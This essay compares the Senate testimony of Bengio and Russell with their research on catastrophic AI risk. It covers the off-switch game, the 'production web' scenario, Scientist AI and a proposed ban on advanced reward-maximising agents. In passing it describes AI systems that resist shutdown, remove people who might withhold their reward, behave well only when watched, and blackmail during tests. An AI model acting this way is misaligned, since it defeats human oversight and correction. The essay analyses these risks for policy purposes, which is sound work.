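Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth -10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 2. If it lets the user decide, and the user switches it off whenever the plan is bad, for a value of 0, the expected value is 6. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

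This reason depends on the machine's uncertainty and the user's judgement. If the machine were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking. If the user chose wrongly 40% of the time, letting the user decide would be worth only 2, the same as acting immediately. If the user were wrong more often, the machine would do better to ignore the switch.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), dated less than six weeks before the hearing, points out other limits. Designers can specify the game wrongly. A machine may also change a user's preferences, which the simplest version of the game doesn't deal with. Serving a whole society is much harder than serving one user, because people want different things.

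In his note to the senators, Russell wrote that the technology was "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as a legal requirement. That is a good reason to leave it out of a bill, but senators who read about King Midas learned very little about how a machine might avoid his mistake. Bengio's passage about an AI that resists being turned off links to a paper on the off switch by Russell and colleagues, which also explains when a machine would allow itself to be turned off.

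Bengio also left the design he preferred out of his testimony. He had written on his blog that the safest AI he could imagine had "no agency at all" and only understood the world. In the FAQ he was "quite confident" that people could build a superhuman system that safely answered questions. He added that a simple program could turn it into an agent, as AutoGPT had done with ChatGPT, so even a safe design would need rules about its use.

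*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with Cohen and others, develops this into a proposal for "Scientist AI", a system that would propose theories to explain what it observed and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also check another AI's plans and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. In an interview with Pomeroy and Whiting (2026), Bengio presented his solution as AI with no hidden agenda. By then he was also telling legislators about this research, and he described LawZero to the Canadian Senate in March 2026.

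### Many AI systems instead of one

Critch and Russell praised Bengio's May post as a clear argument about a single misaligned AI, but argued that looking at single systems was not enough. They also criticized Russell's own book for treating humanity as one person and all its machines as one machine.

*TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* sorts large-scale harms using yes-or-no questions, a method borrowed from safety engineering. The questions are whether one group was responsible for the AI, whether it expected a major effect, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was a state. The answers place every case in one of six types of risk. One type covers AI that has much bigger effects than its makers expected, for example after leaking from a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description fairly well.

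Of the types of harm Critch and Russell describe, the one that differs most from the Senate testimony is harm for which no single group is responsible. They cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

The paper's main story describes a crash that people cannot reverse. Companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. The more automated companies are faster and cheaper, so the others copy them or fail. Eventually automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing supply all of one another's needs, in what the paper calls a "production web". These companies no longer need people as workers or customers. By the time people realise the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen,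 they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

In this story, no AI has to deceive its makers or seize power suddenly, but governments have to fail for years to stop a danger that grows in public, even though they write the laws that let companies own things. Critch and Russell answered that oil and tobacco companies have resisted regulation for decades, and that automated companies might act much faster. Other researchers have since developed similar ideas. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes work on "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of politics, the economy or culture.

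Almost none of this reached the senators. Russell listed the paper in a note and wrote that fully automated online companies would soon appear and gradually extend into the physical world. A reader who knew the production web would recognise it in that sentence, but the sentence gave senators no reason to see a route to extinction.

The table compares the two scientists' written testimony with their earlier writing. Russell's first entry comes from *Human Compatible*, where he suggested a timeline of about eighty years and counted language among the abilities that still needed a breakthrough.

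| Premise | Scientist | For readers | In written testimony | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may soon exceed people | Bengio | 95% confidence in 5 to 20 years | A few years to a couple of decades; "significant probability" of a few years | Strengthened |
| | Russell | About eighty years | No date of his own; colleagues' much shorter estimates | Strengthened |
| It may pursue unintended goals | Bengio | Seizing rewards; companies that lobby | Contracts; survival as a means to another goal | Softened |
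| | Russell | Fixed objectives, with assistance games as the remedy | King Midas; goals learned by imitation | Problem strengthened, remedy nearly dropped |
| It could do mass harm | Bengio | "Genocidal humans" with a rogue AI | "Bad actors"; an AI with a bank account | Kept, in milder words |
| | Russell | Automated companies exhaust food, water and air | Toxins and viruses; automated companies in one sentence | Mostly dropped |
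| People might not notice or stop it | Bengio | Obstacles to unplugging; competition favours autonomous AI | An AI that resists shutdown; loopholes | Softened |
| | Russell | Gradual dependence, with nobody responsible | Opacity; deception in passing | Dropped and replaced |
| Governments should act before proof | Bengio | Ban autonomous AI beyond GPT-4 | Licences, registration and audits; bans on some systems | Softened |
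| | Russell | Regulate algorithms like food and drugs; watch how they interact | Makers must show safety; a new agency | Partly kept |

### Present harms and national security

Both scientists discussed present harms much more in their Senate testimony than in their papers on catastrophe. Bengio mentions discrimination and disinformation mainly as background in his May post, but he returns repeatedly to democracy and national security in his testimony. Russell told senators about lawyers fined for citing court cases that ChatGPT invented. He also warned that chatbots might gradually make Americans more hostile to China, and so make nuclear war more likely.

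Russell's paper with Critch gives a reason for discussing such harms together with extinction. It calls racism, misinformation and election interference "risk factors" because they weaken a society's ability to function and survive. In his testimony, Russell puts present harms and the risks of AGI under separate headings and doesn't explain this connection.

Bengio's slides for a California Assembly committee, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also make the danger seem closer. Their title is nearly the same as the 2025 paper's, but it replaces "superintelligent" with "frontier AI", which shifts attention to the most advanced systems companies have now. One slide gives the economic value of AGI as around $14 trillion, a thousandth of Russell's figure. This is probably a mistake, since Bengio had earlier called Russell's estimate in the quadrillions plausible.

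### The ban proposed in *Science*

In April 2024 Bengio and Russell joined Cohen and two legal scholars to propose a stricter rule than either had emphasised to the senators. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Such an agent, if trained to maximise its reward, has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they might withhold that reward.

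They argued that tests would probably not reveal this. A safe test gives the agent no real opportunity to take control, so passing it is weak evidence of what the agent would do with one. A test that gave it a real opportunity could itself cause the disaster. They concluded that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

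Tests have since exposed a lot of misbehaviour, including blackmail, so they work on some systems. The paper's claim is about more capable agents, which might have stronger reasons to behave well while people are watching. But regulators would have to decide what level of capability is dangerous without being able to rely on tests, and companies would have a strong incentive to say that their own agents fell below it.

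The main rule Russell proposed to the Senate was that companies should withdraw a system once it did something unacceptable, whereas the *Science* proposal would prevent some systems from being built at all.

### The sources they cited

Russell's written testimony has 44 notes, and Bengio's contains 26 different links. The table sorts them by kind. Any of Russell's notes that cites both a news article and the research behind it counts as a peer-reviewed paper.

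| Kind of source | Russell's notes | Bengio's links |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 10 | 2 |
| Preprints (papers released before peer review) | 3 | 7 |
| Books and book chapters | 6 | 1 |
| News and magazines | 11 | 6 |
| Blogs, videos and other websites | 4 | 4 |
| Official documents, public statements and policy papers | 3 | 6 |
| A lecture, a personal message, and comments without a source | 7 | 0 |

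Bengio cites few peer-reviewed papers in his testimony, but this is a weak reason to distrust him, because machine learning researchers often cite preprints months before a journal or conference accepts them. He had cited more peer-reviewed papers in his May blog post, where the eight numbered notes include four.

Ten notes in Russell's testimony cite peer-reviewed papers. Four of them concern the history or theory of AI, and two concern hidden weaknesses in trained networks. The other four cover recommender systems, toxic molecules, doubts about language models, and software that carries a proof of its own safety. None of the papers shows an advanced AI escaping human control. On that subject, Russell referred senators to three books, one of them his own, and to the preprint he had written with Critch.

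He had little choice in 2023, because there were no such incidents to study. The research he cited supported the claims about opacity and unreliable behaviour much better than the claim that people would lose control, but a senator who saw 44 notes could easily have assumed that it supported every step of the argument equally well.

### Why the testimony differs

Lack of time explains many of the cuts in the five-minute speeches, but it poorly explains what the written statements leave out. Russell's written statement had room for a draughts program that appeared on television in 1956 and a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment. The *Science* paper covers both the argument about rewards and the proposed ban in three pages, far fewer than either scientist submitted to the Senate.

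The committee's remit explains more of the differences. Russell wrote that dealing with job losses was "beyond the purview of this Subcommittee", that the gradual enfeeblement of society was not directly related to the hearing, and that military weapons fell under another jurisdiction. Bengio's May post had ended with proposals to reduce inequality, provide mental health care worldwide and abolish war, so that fewer people would want to use AI to kill. He probably left these out of his testimony for the same reason. Nine days after the hearing, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US advisory committee that the first priority should be talks with China, which his written statement to the Senate does not mention.

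Russell more likely left out the production web to be persuasive than because of the remit, since he and Critch had presented it as a problem for regulators. One machine with a bad goal is easier to picture than an economy that nobody controls. Russell kept King Midas, Szilard's walk and the aliens' email from *Human Compatible*, but reduced the mathematics of assistance games to a note. Bengio kept the comparison with companies but removed the mention of lobbying, which might have annoyed politicians.

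Neither scientist has said that this was his reason, and adapting an argument to its audience is not dishonest. Both also told the Senate things that weakened their case. Russell said that breakthroughs were still missing, and Bengio acknowledged "great uncertainties". Bengio's silence about LeCun's disagreement is harder to defend, because he used LeCun's name to support his forecast.

A change of view explains little of the difference between Bengio's texts, because he had changed his mind before he wrote any of them. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published that August, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore harmful uses of his research, and had paid too little attention to loss of control. Within six weeks, he gave 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI in June, told the Senate in July that loss of control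 could emerge in "as little as a few years", and told the advisory committee in August that it might take as little as five. He also proposed a ban in May 2023 and again in April 2024, but only a weaker version in between. He is more likely to have adjusted his wording for each audience than to have changed his mind twice.

Russell may have changed his view. In July 2023 he told the senators that nobody could yet define the class of AI systems whose further development might threaten humanity's existence. Less than nine months later, he co-authored a paper that defined one. Six months before Russell testified, Cohen had urged the House of Commons to restrict the same kind of agent, so a colleague's argument that was already public may have persuaded Russell.
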